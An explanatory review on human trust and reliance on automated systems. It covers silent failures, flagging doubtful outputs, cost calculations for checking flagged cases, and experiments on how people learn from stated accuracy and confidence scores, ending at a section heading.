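# Trust in automated systems after unannounced failures, and whether warnings sustain reliance

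## What do trust, reliance and silent failure mean?

Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study trust in automation. They look at how people judge, case by case, whether to go along with a machine that makes or recommends decisions. Users of autopilots, chatbots, credit-scoring models and programs that read medical scans all have to make this judgment. None of these systems is right every time, so a user can err by following a bad output or by rejecting a good one. To address both errors, AI safety researchers have proposed building models that warn the user when an input looks unusual.

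Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much of the later literature builds on, gives examples of both errors. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

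### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's output or leaving it unchecked. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, roughly how capable it is of doing the job.

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each change while the other two stay the same. Suppose a hospital pharmacist uses a program that checks doses. A colleague tells her about a mistake the program made elsewhere, so she trusts it less, but she relies on it as much as before because hospital rules require her to act on its output. On a short-staffed night she has no time to double-check, so she relies on the program more without trusting it more. Then the manufacturer ships an update with a faulty table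 for one drug. This makes the program less trustworthy, but she doesn't know about the fault, so her trust and reliance stay the same.

Lee and See explain the gaps between trust and reliance with a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Workload and a person's confidence in their own skill interfere with this sequence, and sometimes switching the automation on takes more effort than it saves. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, make the stronger claim that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when such factors are at work.

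Trust is also only loosely linked to trustworthiness. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, observe that some people will refuse to trust even the best system, and that people often trust a poor one. Users only ever have an impression of the system, which Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, call perceived trustworthiness to distinguish it from actual trustworthiness.

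Some researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, rather than as an attitude. Schlicker and colleagues adopt this definition, which comes from research on organisations. Lee and See object that a willingness to act already mixes trust with other influences on action. The disagreement matters little for most purposes, since both definitions separate trust from what people actually do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, also distinguishes the attitude from the behavioural choice, and notes that chat records leave users' private beliefs largely unobserved.

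### Four possible outcomes

A system's output is either right or wrong, and the user either follows it or rejects it. Schoeffer and colleagues base their analysis on the four resulting cases.

| | User follows the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Good decision | Under-reliance |
| **System is wrong** | Over-reliance | Good decision |

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding or checking it when it is wrong. These cases lie on the table's diagonal from top left to bottom right. Over-reliance is following a wrong output. Under-reliance is rejecting a right one or checking it unnecessarily. The table simplifies by assuming a yes-or-no choice with one correct answer. Lee and See point out that reliance is often a matter of degree, as when a person half-watches an autopilot.

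How often someone follows a system's recommendations is a poor measure of how well they rely on it. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a system that makes ten recommendations, seven of them right. A user who follows all ten makes seven good decisions, and one who rejects all ten makes three. A user who follows exactly seven can make anywhere from four to ten good decisions. All ten are good if the three rejected recommendations are the three errors. Only four are good if the three rejected recommendations were right, because the user then follows all three errors. A user who picked which seven to follow at random would average 5.8 good decisions.

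Some researchers think that even this table is too coarse. Consider a user who would have made the same mistake without any help. The table counts that as over-reliance, though the machine may have had no influence at all. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used the plain version and ten that used a stricter one. The stricter version leaves out cases where the user's own first answer and the machine's advice were both right or both wrong, and looks at what the user did in the rest. It requires people to answer once before they see the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no such first answer, and that people who have given one may cling to it. (Two further experiments in the review used a third scheme, which asks whether the machine's influence on the user helped or harmed.)

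The older terms "misuse" and "disuse" are similar to over-reliance and under-reliance. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. They used "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing automation, and named false alarms as a common cause. Both terms come from settings like cockpits and control rooms, where an operator switches a system on or off, and they often describe how a person uses a system over time. The table instead defines over-reliance and under-reliance for a single output.

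### Two meanings of calibration

To calibrate is to adjust one quantity to match another. Trust researchers use the word for two different kinds of match, which are easy to confuse.

Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Trust can match capability on average without following its changes from moment to moment. Trust that does follow them has what Lee and See call high temporal specificity, which matters a good deal for warnings.

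Confidence calibration involves no user at all. Many models attach a probability to each answer, and this second kind of calibration is the match between that stated confidence and how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give a plain test: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

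P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model states 90% confidence on each of 100 cases and gets 70 of them right, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. A common summary measure is expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bands by stated confidence and averages the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, weighted by the number of predictions in the band. Here all 100 predictions fall in one band, so the error is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20.

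Trust depends on the user. Someone who takes the 90% at face value overtrusts the model. Someone who has learned over months of use to expect about seven right answers in ten has well-calibrated trust, even though the model is badly calibrated. If an engineer corrected the model so that it stated 70%, a newcomer who ignored the number and assumed that computers are always right would still overtrust it.

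The corrected model's confidence is perfectly calibrated because its confidence is 70% for every case and it is right 70% of the time. A user who expects it to be right 70% of the time also has perfectly calibrated trust. But neither the model's confidence nor the user's trust helps identify which answers are wrong. To do that, the user needs a signal that differs between right and wrong answers.

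### Silent failures

A silent failure is a wrong output that comes with no sign that it may be wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, wrote that classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, often fail silently by giving wrong answers with high confidence. Their example was a medical model that keeps issuing confident diagnoses when it should pass difficult cases to a person. The term is still used this way. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, study image classifiers that automatically accept their own prediction if its confidence is above a set threshold and withhold it otherwise, so a wrong prediction is accepted if its confidence is high enough.

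Whether a failure is silent depends on what the user is shown. A model may compute a low probability for its answer, but if the screen shows only the answer, the user sees no sign of trouble. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an accurate judgement of a system from a justified one. The pharmacist with the faulty update made good use of every cue she had, so her judgement of the program was justified, but it was still wrong. The researchers caution against accusing such a user of poorly calibrated trust when the relevant cue was never available, and suggest working to make better cues available instead.

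People also call a failure "opaque", which can mean that no warning came before the user acted or that nobody can explain the error afterwards. Either can occur alone. A dosing program that works from a printed list of rules might recommend ten times the right dose without warning, and the pharmacist could later find the misplaced decimal point in the list. A neural network might mark a scan as doubtful and then get it wrong, for reasons its own developers cannot reconstruct. Only the dosing program's failure was silent. Users can act on a warning before they decide, but an explanation afterwards can help only with later decisions.

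The distinction between silent and announced failures is less clear when a system explains its output. Peters and Visser note that explanations can reveal problems that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, such as a prediction that rests on a false causal connection. Such an explanation serves as a warning if the user reads it and sees what is wrong with it.

### Unusual inputs

One suspected source of silent failures is out-of-distribution input, meaning input unlike the data the model was trained on. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on handwritten digits and then gave it handwritten characters that were not digits. The classifier had to divide its probability among the ten digits, with no option for "none of these", and its top choice received an average probability of 86%. For random visual noise, the average was 91%. They also trained a model to judge whether film reviews were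 favourable and then gave it reviews of consumer products. Its top choice averaged 62%. With two possible answers, the minimum is 50%, so the model's probabilities did reflect some uncertainty.

Out-of-distribution inputs do not always cause silent failures. A model trained only on film reviews may well judge correctly whether a product review is favourable. A model can also fail silently on ordinary inputs. The digit classifier got 1.69% of its normal test digits wrong, and its average probability on those errors was 86%, the same as for the foreign characters. Shin and Kim treat a confident mistake on a familiar kind of image as a different problem from an anomalous image. A detector that flagged only unusual inputs would therefore miss some errors and flag some correct answers.

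### Flags and general notices

A flag is a warning attached to one output or input, such as a mark on a scan that the model may have misread. A flag on an output that was correct is a false alarm. A general notice applies to the whole system, like the line "this AI can make mistakes" under a chat window.

In the earlier example, a general notice that the model is right 70% of the time may lead users who believed it infallible to lower their trust to about the right level. But the notice appears beside good and bad answers alike, so it cannot help users choose between them. A flag can, if it appears on bad answers more often than on good ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares the two directly in a randomised online experiment in which 400 people worked on logic questions and estimated numbers from images. One aid was a permanent disclaimer about relying on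 the model, which is a general notice. Another highlighted individual words with high model uncertainty, which works as a flag.

### What studies actually measure

These distinctions are harder to maintain in experiments than in definitions. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, yet researchers measure them in largely the same way, often by counting how many times people agree with the machine and follow it. This count is a poor measure of either. A person who follows seven out of ten recommendations from a system that is right seven times in ten seems to rely on it exactly as much as they should, but may be making good decisions anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time.

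The confusion comes partly from definitions. Schlicker and colleagues find three meanings of "calibrated trust" in the literature, and one of them, accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, actually describes appropriate reliance. They also point out that a widely used scale for trust in automation mixes statements about trust with statements about the system's integrity and the user's familiarity with it. Raees and Papangelis conclude that people's ratings of their own trust do not show whether they rely on a system appropriately. A rise in reported trust after a change to a system is therefore weak evidence that people have become better at using it.

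A deeper objection, from Benk and Sokol, is that the whole scheme presupposes a known right answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is in fact shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. By the two-by-two table this was a good decision, since the system was right and the user followed it. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is a useful idea for well-defined problems, which would seem to include reading digits and checking doses against a reference. Much of what people now ask chatbots is not well defined, so it can be hard to say what would count as over-reliance, or even as a failure.

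## Why might warnings keep people using a system?

The case for warnings grew out of tasks with right answers, mainly image recognition. In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) complained that computer vision programs fail often and "abruptly without warning or explanation". Engineers had worked hard to make failures less frequent but had mostly ignored the lack of warning or explanation. The researchers wanted programs to issue a warning whenever they were unlikely to handle an image well. A robot could then skip the bad frame and wait for a better one, and a person using an app could make an informed decision about whether to believe its output.

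They also addressed why engineers who can predict that a program will fail on an image don't use that knowledge to prevent the failure. One reason is that knowing an answer is wrong often gives little help in finding the right one. A program that labels every pixel of a street scene has an enormous number of possible outputs, and ruling out one leaves nearly all the rest. Another reason is that standard training rewards a classifier for correct labels but does nothing explicit to lower its confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

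Two papers from 2016 brought the argument into AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of open research problems, includes the case of a classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that no person checks the diagnosis. According to Hendrycks and Gimpel, classifiers that fail silently, with no sign that they are mistaken, "can limit their adoption or cause serious accidents". In medicine, they wrote, unflagged misdiagnoses could "blockade future machine learning technologies", keeping better models out of hospitals.

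Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, put more weight on over-reliance. The people who monitor a model need to know when to trust it and when to override it. If they can't tell, they "may unduly defer to models and cede too much control". Hendrycks and colleagues still worry about lost adoption, but by the public. Severe accidents such as Chernobyl can make people distrust a whole technology and keep them from enjoying its benefits.

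Researchers still argue for warnings. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), a research agenda for data visualisation, describes signalling model failures clearly as an obligation. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) adds that a system's explanations can still look reasonable when its answers are wrong, which makes silent failures harder to spot. It proposes a monitor designed to return "I do not know here" rather than a confident error. Using the monitor to withhold outputs cut error by 28%, but this result does not show how users would respond.

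All this work offers little evidence about users. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can decline to answer and lists greater user trust among the benefits, but cites no study of it. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses "assurance" for any property or behaviour of a system that raises or lowers a user's trust. He had already observed that many engineers who build assurances treat trust informally, so it is unclear how well the assurances would work in practice.

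### The argument in five premises

None of these papers sets out the argument step by step, but it seems to need the following premises. The right-hand column lists the later sections that test each premise.

| Premise | Tested in |
|---|---|
| 1. Systems meet inputs they cannot handle. | "Can a model tell that an input is unusual?" |
| 2. After a silent failure, users cannot tell which outputs are bad. | "How do people learn how far to rely on a system?", "What does an unannounced failure do to trust?" and "What happens when nobody notices the failure?" |
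| 3. A detector can mark most of the bad outputs. | "Can a model tell that an input is unusual?" |
| 4. Users notice the marks and act on them. | "Do flags on doubtful outputs keep reliance appropriate?" and "When do warnings stop working?" |
| 5. So users catch the errors and go on trusting the unmarked outputs. | "Do flags on doubtful outputs keep reliance appropriate?" |

The least controversial premise is that systems will receive inputs they cannot handle. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, flew small drones through forest and argued that even a vision program with a perfect score on standard test images will eventually fail on some input, such as an overexposed or badly blurred frame. Engineers can write rules for some of these conditions but can't foresee them all. The same problem occurs in medicine. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your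 Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used photographs of skin complaints in which 26 common conditions made up about 80% of cases. The rest were spread over many rare conditions, some with a single case each. A classifier that can only name the 26 common conditions will get every rare one wrong, however well it was trained.

To warn users reliably, a detector has to catch familiar but ambiguous inputs as well as unfamiliar ones. Two skin conditions may look alike in a photograph, for example. Hendrickx and colleagues treat such ambiguity as a separate reason for a model to decline to answer. Detectors are often trained models themselves, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that such safety checks "may fail silently and unpredictably" on unfamiliar data. If a detector misses a bad output, the user may take the lack of a warning as reassurance.

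The last premise follows from the others only if people keep trusting the unmarked outputs. Someone who sees a great many outputs marked as doubtful might instead decide that the whole system is poor.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinic runs 1,000 skin images through a model, which gets 100 of them wrong. Acting on a wrong answer costs 10 units. Having a specialist check an image costs 1 unit, and we assume for now that the specialist is always right.

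The total is 1,000 units whether the clinic follows every output, including the 100 errors, or checks all 1,000 images. If a detector flags 80 of the errors and 90 of the 900 correct outputs, the clinic can check only those 170 images, for 170 units, and follow the other outputs. The 20 unflagged errors add 200 units, so the total falls to 370.

| What the clinic does | Checks | Errors left | Total cost |
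|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Checks everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Checks 170 images chosen at random | 170 | 83 | 1,000 |
| Checks the 170 flagged images | 170 | 20 | 370 |
| Checks a random half of the flagged images | 85 | 60 | 685 |
| Checks the flagged images and a random half of the others | 585 | 10 | 685 |

The rows with random choices give averages. Checking 170 images at random saves nothing, so the whole saving comes from flags being more likely to appear on errors than on correct outputs. A perfect detector would flag only the 100 errors and reduce the cost to 100, so this one saves 630 of a possible 900 units.

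The table also shows that the saving depends on how people respond to the flags. Half of it disappears if they ignore half the flags, or if they check every flagged image but distrust the system so much that they also check half of the unflagged ones.

If the model flagged nothing and the clinic followed all its output, it would have to make only 37 errors instead of 100 to reach a cost of 370. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, similarly argue that if a person will redo the doubtful cases anyway, a model's accuracy matters only on the cases the person leaves to it. They trained models to maximise the joint result of person and model instead of the model's accuracy alone. The expected benefit, calculated from the models' own probabilities, mostly rose. But measured by actual outcomes, the joint result fell on all four of their real-world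 datasets, which suggests that the principle is hard to apply in practice.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a check. Following the output costs pL on average, and checking it costs c. So the clinic should check when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

In the example, c/L is 1/10, so a check is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%. Without flags, every image has exactly a 10% chance of error, so following the system on every image and checking every image work out equally well on average.

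The flags split the images into two groups with very different error rates. Of the 170 flagged outputs, 80 (47%) are wrong, so following one loses 4.7 units on average, and a check that uses 1 unit is worthwhile. Only 20 of the 830 unflagged outputs (2.4%) are wrong. Checking these isn't worthwhile, because following one loses only about 0.24 units on average.

A version of this rule dates to 1970, when C. K. Chow studied programs that may decline to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it with a penalty of 1 for an error and c for declining. The program should answer only if the probability of its preferred answer is above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the program needs a probability above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A plain mark can therefore give users everything they need for this decision, provided that the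 designer set the threshold using penalties that fit those users.

Costs vary a lot, though. If an error costs 50 units instead of 10, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 2%, and the unflagged images exceed that. The clinic should then check everything, for 1,000 units, because relying on the flags would cost 1,170. If an error costs only 2 units, following everything costs 200 and acting on the flags costs 210, so the clinic should ignore the flags. With this detector, flags are useful only when an error costs between about 2 and 41 times as much as a check. A missed melanoma surely costs more than that, so continued trust in unflagged outputs may be the wrong result where the stakes are highest, unless the detector misses far fewer errors than this one does.

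The assumption of a perfect specialist also has to go. Bansal and colleagues let the person be right with probability a. A correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and working the case out by hand costs λ in effort. If q is the chance that the model is right, the person should accept its answer when

q − (1 − q)β ≥ a − (1 − a)β − λ,

which simplifies to q ≥ a − λ/(1 + β). With a = 1, λ = 1 and β = 9, the difference between a right and a wrong decision is 10 units and the threshold is 0.9, as before. If the specialist is right only 95% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.85, and checking makes sense only when the chance of error is above 15%. Acting on the flags would then cost 455 units. Checking everything would cost 1,500, which is worse than never checking at all.

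This formula assumes that people act rationally, take the model's stated confidence as accurate and judge every case equally well. The last assumption is doubtful for flagged images, since a photograph that is hard for a model to classify may well be hard for a dermatologist too. Checks may also get worse as their number grows. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) treats the loss from a person's decisions as dependent on how many cases the machine passes on. A detector that flags more images could then make each check less reliable, as well as adding false alarms.

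Guha Roy and colleagues set penalties for a system's responses to real skin images. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for needlessly declining to name a common condition, and 0 for declining to name a rare one. They call these figures rough approximations, and a dermatologist approved them. If all 100 errors in the example involved rare conditions, the flags would reduce the total penalty from 100 to 65, a much smaller reduction than from 1,000 to 370. The researchers label wrong answers as mistakes that erode trust, but they assumed this effect when they set the penalties and did not measure it in users.

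### Keeping users and keeping them safe

The argument includes an adoption claim, that warnings keep people using a system, and a safety claim, that warnings get people to use it only where they should. Both hold in the example, where the clinic keeps using the model for 830 images and has a specialist look at the other 170. But if the developer measured success by how many outputs people follow, the best result would be a clinic that follows all 1,000, including the errors.

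People can be more willing to adopt a system that doesn't warn them of its failures, even though this makes it less safe. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, point out that organisations rarely adopt an obviously broken system, so one that seems competent enough for routine trust may be more dangerous. They describe a "calibration debt" that builds up when a run of satisfactory results leads people to rely on a system more than it deserves, while severe failures are too rare to correct them. They propose aiming for justified trust rather than maximum trust. The paper is a perspective piece and offers no new measurements of this debt's size.

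Warnings may instead drive people away from a system. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) cites an earlier finding that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's trust in an AI system and made their own answers more accurate. That improves safety but may discourage people from using the system. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* describes a similar effect in a Salt Lake City air-quality project, where displays that flagged uncertain measurements got less engagement than displays with confident readings, even when the confident readings later proved inaccurate. The article predicts that people would likewise abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. The air-quality example is an anecdote without figures and the chatbot prediction is a guess, but both count against the claim that warnings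 keep people using a system.

The harm from losing users depends on where they go. If the clinic finds 170 flags tiresome and returns to examining every image by hand, the loss is 1,000 units and there are no errors, assuming a perfect specialist. If it switches to a rival product that makes the same 100 errors without flagging any, the loss is also 1,000 units, but it falls on patients. A developer who adds honest warnings could therefore drive people to a less safe system.

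The claim that warnings keep people using a system is more plausible for a whole field over many years, which is how Hendrycks and Gimpel framed their worry about medicine. Every developer of medical AI would benefit from avoiding a scandal over misdiagnoses, but only the developer that shows warnings loses impatient customers. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that economic incentives alone will produce safe models, because competing companies often put low costs and an early launch ahead of safety.

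## How do people learn how far to rely on a system?

Unlike the clinic in the earlier example, real users seldom know how often flagged and unflagged outputs are wrong. They judge a system by what its developer tells them, what the screen shows and how the system performs while they use it.

### Faults in a simulated plant

Early experiments on this question used simulated industrial plants. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) ran four experiments with people operating a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could use its automatic controllers or take over by hand. Participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

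Both brief and lasting faults continued to affect trust ratings over several trials. Operators' use of the automation depended only partly on trust. Someone who distrusts a controller may still leave it on if she expects to do worse by hand. A statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in use of the three controllers. The individual biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so some of the model's fit reflects attitudes they already held rather than what they learned at the plant.

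Operators watched automation more often when they distrusted it. An operator who trusts the automation therefore has fewer chances to see it fail.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, built a mathematical model in which trust lags behind performance. Leaving out a term for random fluctuation, trust at each step is a weighted average of earlier trust and the operator's current belief about what the automation can do:

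trust now = (1 − s) × trust before + s × current belief.

Suppose s is 0.2, and trust and belief both stand at 90 on a scale of 100. A fault cuts belief to 50 for one step, after which it returns to 90. Trust falls only to 82, then climbs to 83.6, 84.9 and 85.9. After three faultless steps the operator has regained about half of the lost trust. (These numbers are illustrative, and in the full model belief changes gradually too.)

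Self-confidence follows an equation of the same form. In the model, operators switch to automatic control when their preference for it rises above one threshold, and to manual control when it drops below another. A small loss of trust may therefore leave behaviour unchanged, while a slightly larger one makes an operator abandon the automation.

How much people can learn about a system also depends on whether they are using it. Gao and Lee note that air traffic controllers can see how a radar is working even when they don't accept its information, but people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it. In their model, someone who stops using automation like the sorter drifts back towards their initial belief about it, however well it now works. A person who doubted the sorter from the start may never find out that it works well.

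### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Users of machine-learning models often start with an accuracy figure from the developer's tests. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether such a figure still matters once people have seen the model at work. In their first experiment, 1,994 online workers predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some were told one accuracy figure from earlier tests (60%, 70%, 90% or 95%), and others saw no figure. The model's predictions were the same for everyone. Halfway through, a screen showed participants their own score so far and the model's, which was 80%.

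Before that screen appeared, people followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variance in how often people switched to the model's answer before the screen, but only 1.4% after it. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

How much stated accuracy still influenced people depended on the accuracy they then observed. In a second experiment, with 757 people, stated accuracy was either 60% or 90%. It still affected how often people followed the model when it had made no mistakes in the first half, but had no detectable effect when the model had scored 55%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap in stated accuracy, 50% or 90%, and found an effect even when the model had scored 55%. Observed accuracy affected people's behaviour at both stated levels, although everyone saw identical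 predictions in the second half.

People who read that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it slightly more often after seeing it score only 80%. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model's score with their own, which was lower for all but 68 of the 1,994 participants. The plant operators used their self-confidence in a similar way. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, though, and has an exception. People who read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55% and did even worse themselves did not clearly follow it more than before.

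Twenty cases give little evidence of a model's accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time will, by chance, get 14 or fewer out of 20 right about one time in five. Someone who sees such a run could wrongly conclude that the model's stated accuracy was inflated.

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies could make a system's stated accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily improve reliance.

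An overall accuracy figure, like a general notice, can't help users tell which outputs are more likely to be correct, but a confidence score on each prediction might. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) added such scores to the dating task in an experiment with 1,224 people. Some saw only scores between 50% and 80%, and others only scores between 80% and 100%. They also varied the stated accuracy (60% or 90%) and the accuracy people observed in the first half (55% or 95%). The table gives the results for the second half, when everyone saw the same predictions. Each number is the difference between the higher and lower groups' averages, in standard deviations.

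| Higher versus lower | Belief that predictions were right | Switching to the model's answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed confidence | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Displayed confidence had the largest effect on what people said they believed, but almost no effect on what they did. Rechkemmer and Yin offer two explanations. People may have anchored on the model's displayed confidence, because they reported their beliefs on the same scale from 0 to 1. Or they may switch to the model's answer only when their belief passes some threshold, in which case a moderate rise in belief would often not change what they do.

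This evidence against flags is weaker than it may look. Each person saw either consistently high or consistently low scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would use a low score to pick out a doubtful prediction among confident ones. People also never learned which individual predictions were right, so they couldn't work out how often a prediction with a score of 60% or 90% was correct.

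### Learning what a confidence score is worth

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) supplied that missing feedback. In each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was "right" half the time, so accepting every answer would score 50%.

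The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI. The confidence figures below are medians calculated from the distributions the researchers used.

| Confidence signal | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, trials 1–10 | People's accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
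| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted well to confidence that was consistently too high or too low. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. They could do this because answers given with higher confidence were still more likely to be right, so they only had to change how much confidence they required before accepting an answer.

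The reversed signal was much harder to learn, since high confidence was a bad sign. In that group, 44% of people got no more than 60% of their judgements right over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. The 44% lost most of their initial faith in the confidence scores, but on average they ended up ignoring the scores rather than treating high confidence as a bad sign.

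For experienced users, then, a consistent bias in a model's confidence may do less harm than a confidence score that ranks answers badly. Li and Steyvers suggest that designers might accept some miscalibration if users can learn to correct for it. But the confidence scores in their study were unusually informative. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and even the standard AI's answers with a stated confidence of 60% were right about 96% of the time. Users could learn much less from the confidence scores of the digit classifier described earlier, which averaged 86% on its errors.

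### A model of how people learn

Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model that has two changing quantities, b for baseline trust and w for sensitivity to the AI's confidence. It uses log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance that the person thinks the AI is right, then

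log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(c).

A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes stated confidence at face value. Raising b makes the person believe every answer more. If w is 0, the person ignores stated confidence, and if w is negative, they believe an answer less when its stated confidence is higher. Sensitivity is related to what Lee and See call the resolution of trust, meaning how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

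After each outcome, the person compares what happened with what they expected. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is δ = g − v, and a learning rate α determines how strongly the person responds to it:

new b = b + α × δ

new w = w + α × δ × log-odds(c).

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on conditioning. The researchers estimated separate learning rates for b and w, and for right and wrong answers.

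On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. Suppose that the AI gives an answer at 90% confidence, for which the log-odds are 2.197. The person's log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.197 = 2.116, which is a belief of 89%. The answer turns out to be wrong, so δ is −0.892. With a learning rate of 0.18 throughout,

new b = 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.892 = 0.439

new w = 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.892 × 2.197 = 0.337.

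For the next answer at 90%, the log-odds are 0.439 + 0.337 × 2.197 = 1.179, so belief has dropped from 89% to 76%. This example uses the centre of the range that the researchers assumed for the learning rate before looking at the data, not a fitted value.

Now suppose that the error had come at a stated 30% instead.

| | Error stated at 90% | Error stated at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the answer beforehand | 89% | 50% |
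| Prediction error δ | −0.892 | −0.504 |
| New b | 0.439 | 0.509 |
| New w | 0.337 | 0.767 |
| Belief in the next answer stated at 90% (was 89%) | 76% | 90% |
| Belief in the next answer stated at 30% (was 50%) | 54% | 46% |

The error at 30% confidence barely changes the person's belief in a 90% answer. It is less surprising than an error at higher confidence, so baseline trust falls less. Because the log-odds of 30% are negative, the error also raises w, the weight the person gives to stated confidence. The person has just seen that low confidence can be a good sign of trouble, so they pay more attention to confidence from then on. For answers at 90%, this gain slightly outweighs the loss of baseline trust.

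After the confident error, both b and w fall. The person believes confident answers less and doubtful answers slightly more, and the gap between the two shrinks by more than a third. In this model, discovering a silent failure therefore makes people worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

The size of the difference depends on the learning rates. After errors, the group with the overconfident AI had average fitted rates of 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. With these rates and the same starting values, an error made with 90% confidence reduces belief in the next 90% answer to 82%, and an error made with 30% confidence reduces it to 87%. The confident error still lowers belief further, but the difference is 5 percentage points rather than 14. The model matched 75% of people's individual judgements, so it leaves a good deal of their behaviour unexplained. A betting experiment, described under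 "What does an unannounced failure do to trust?", tests the effect of confident errors more directly.

The fitted rates also suggest that trust can rise faster than it falls, contrary to a common belief. Baseline trust responded far more to successes than to errors when the AI was underconfident (0.51 against 0.14), but more to errors when it was overconfident (0.46 against 0.29). Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from whichever outcome reveals more about the AI's bias.

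### When reported beliefs stay put

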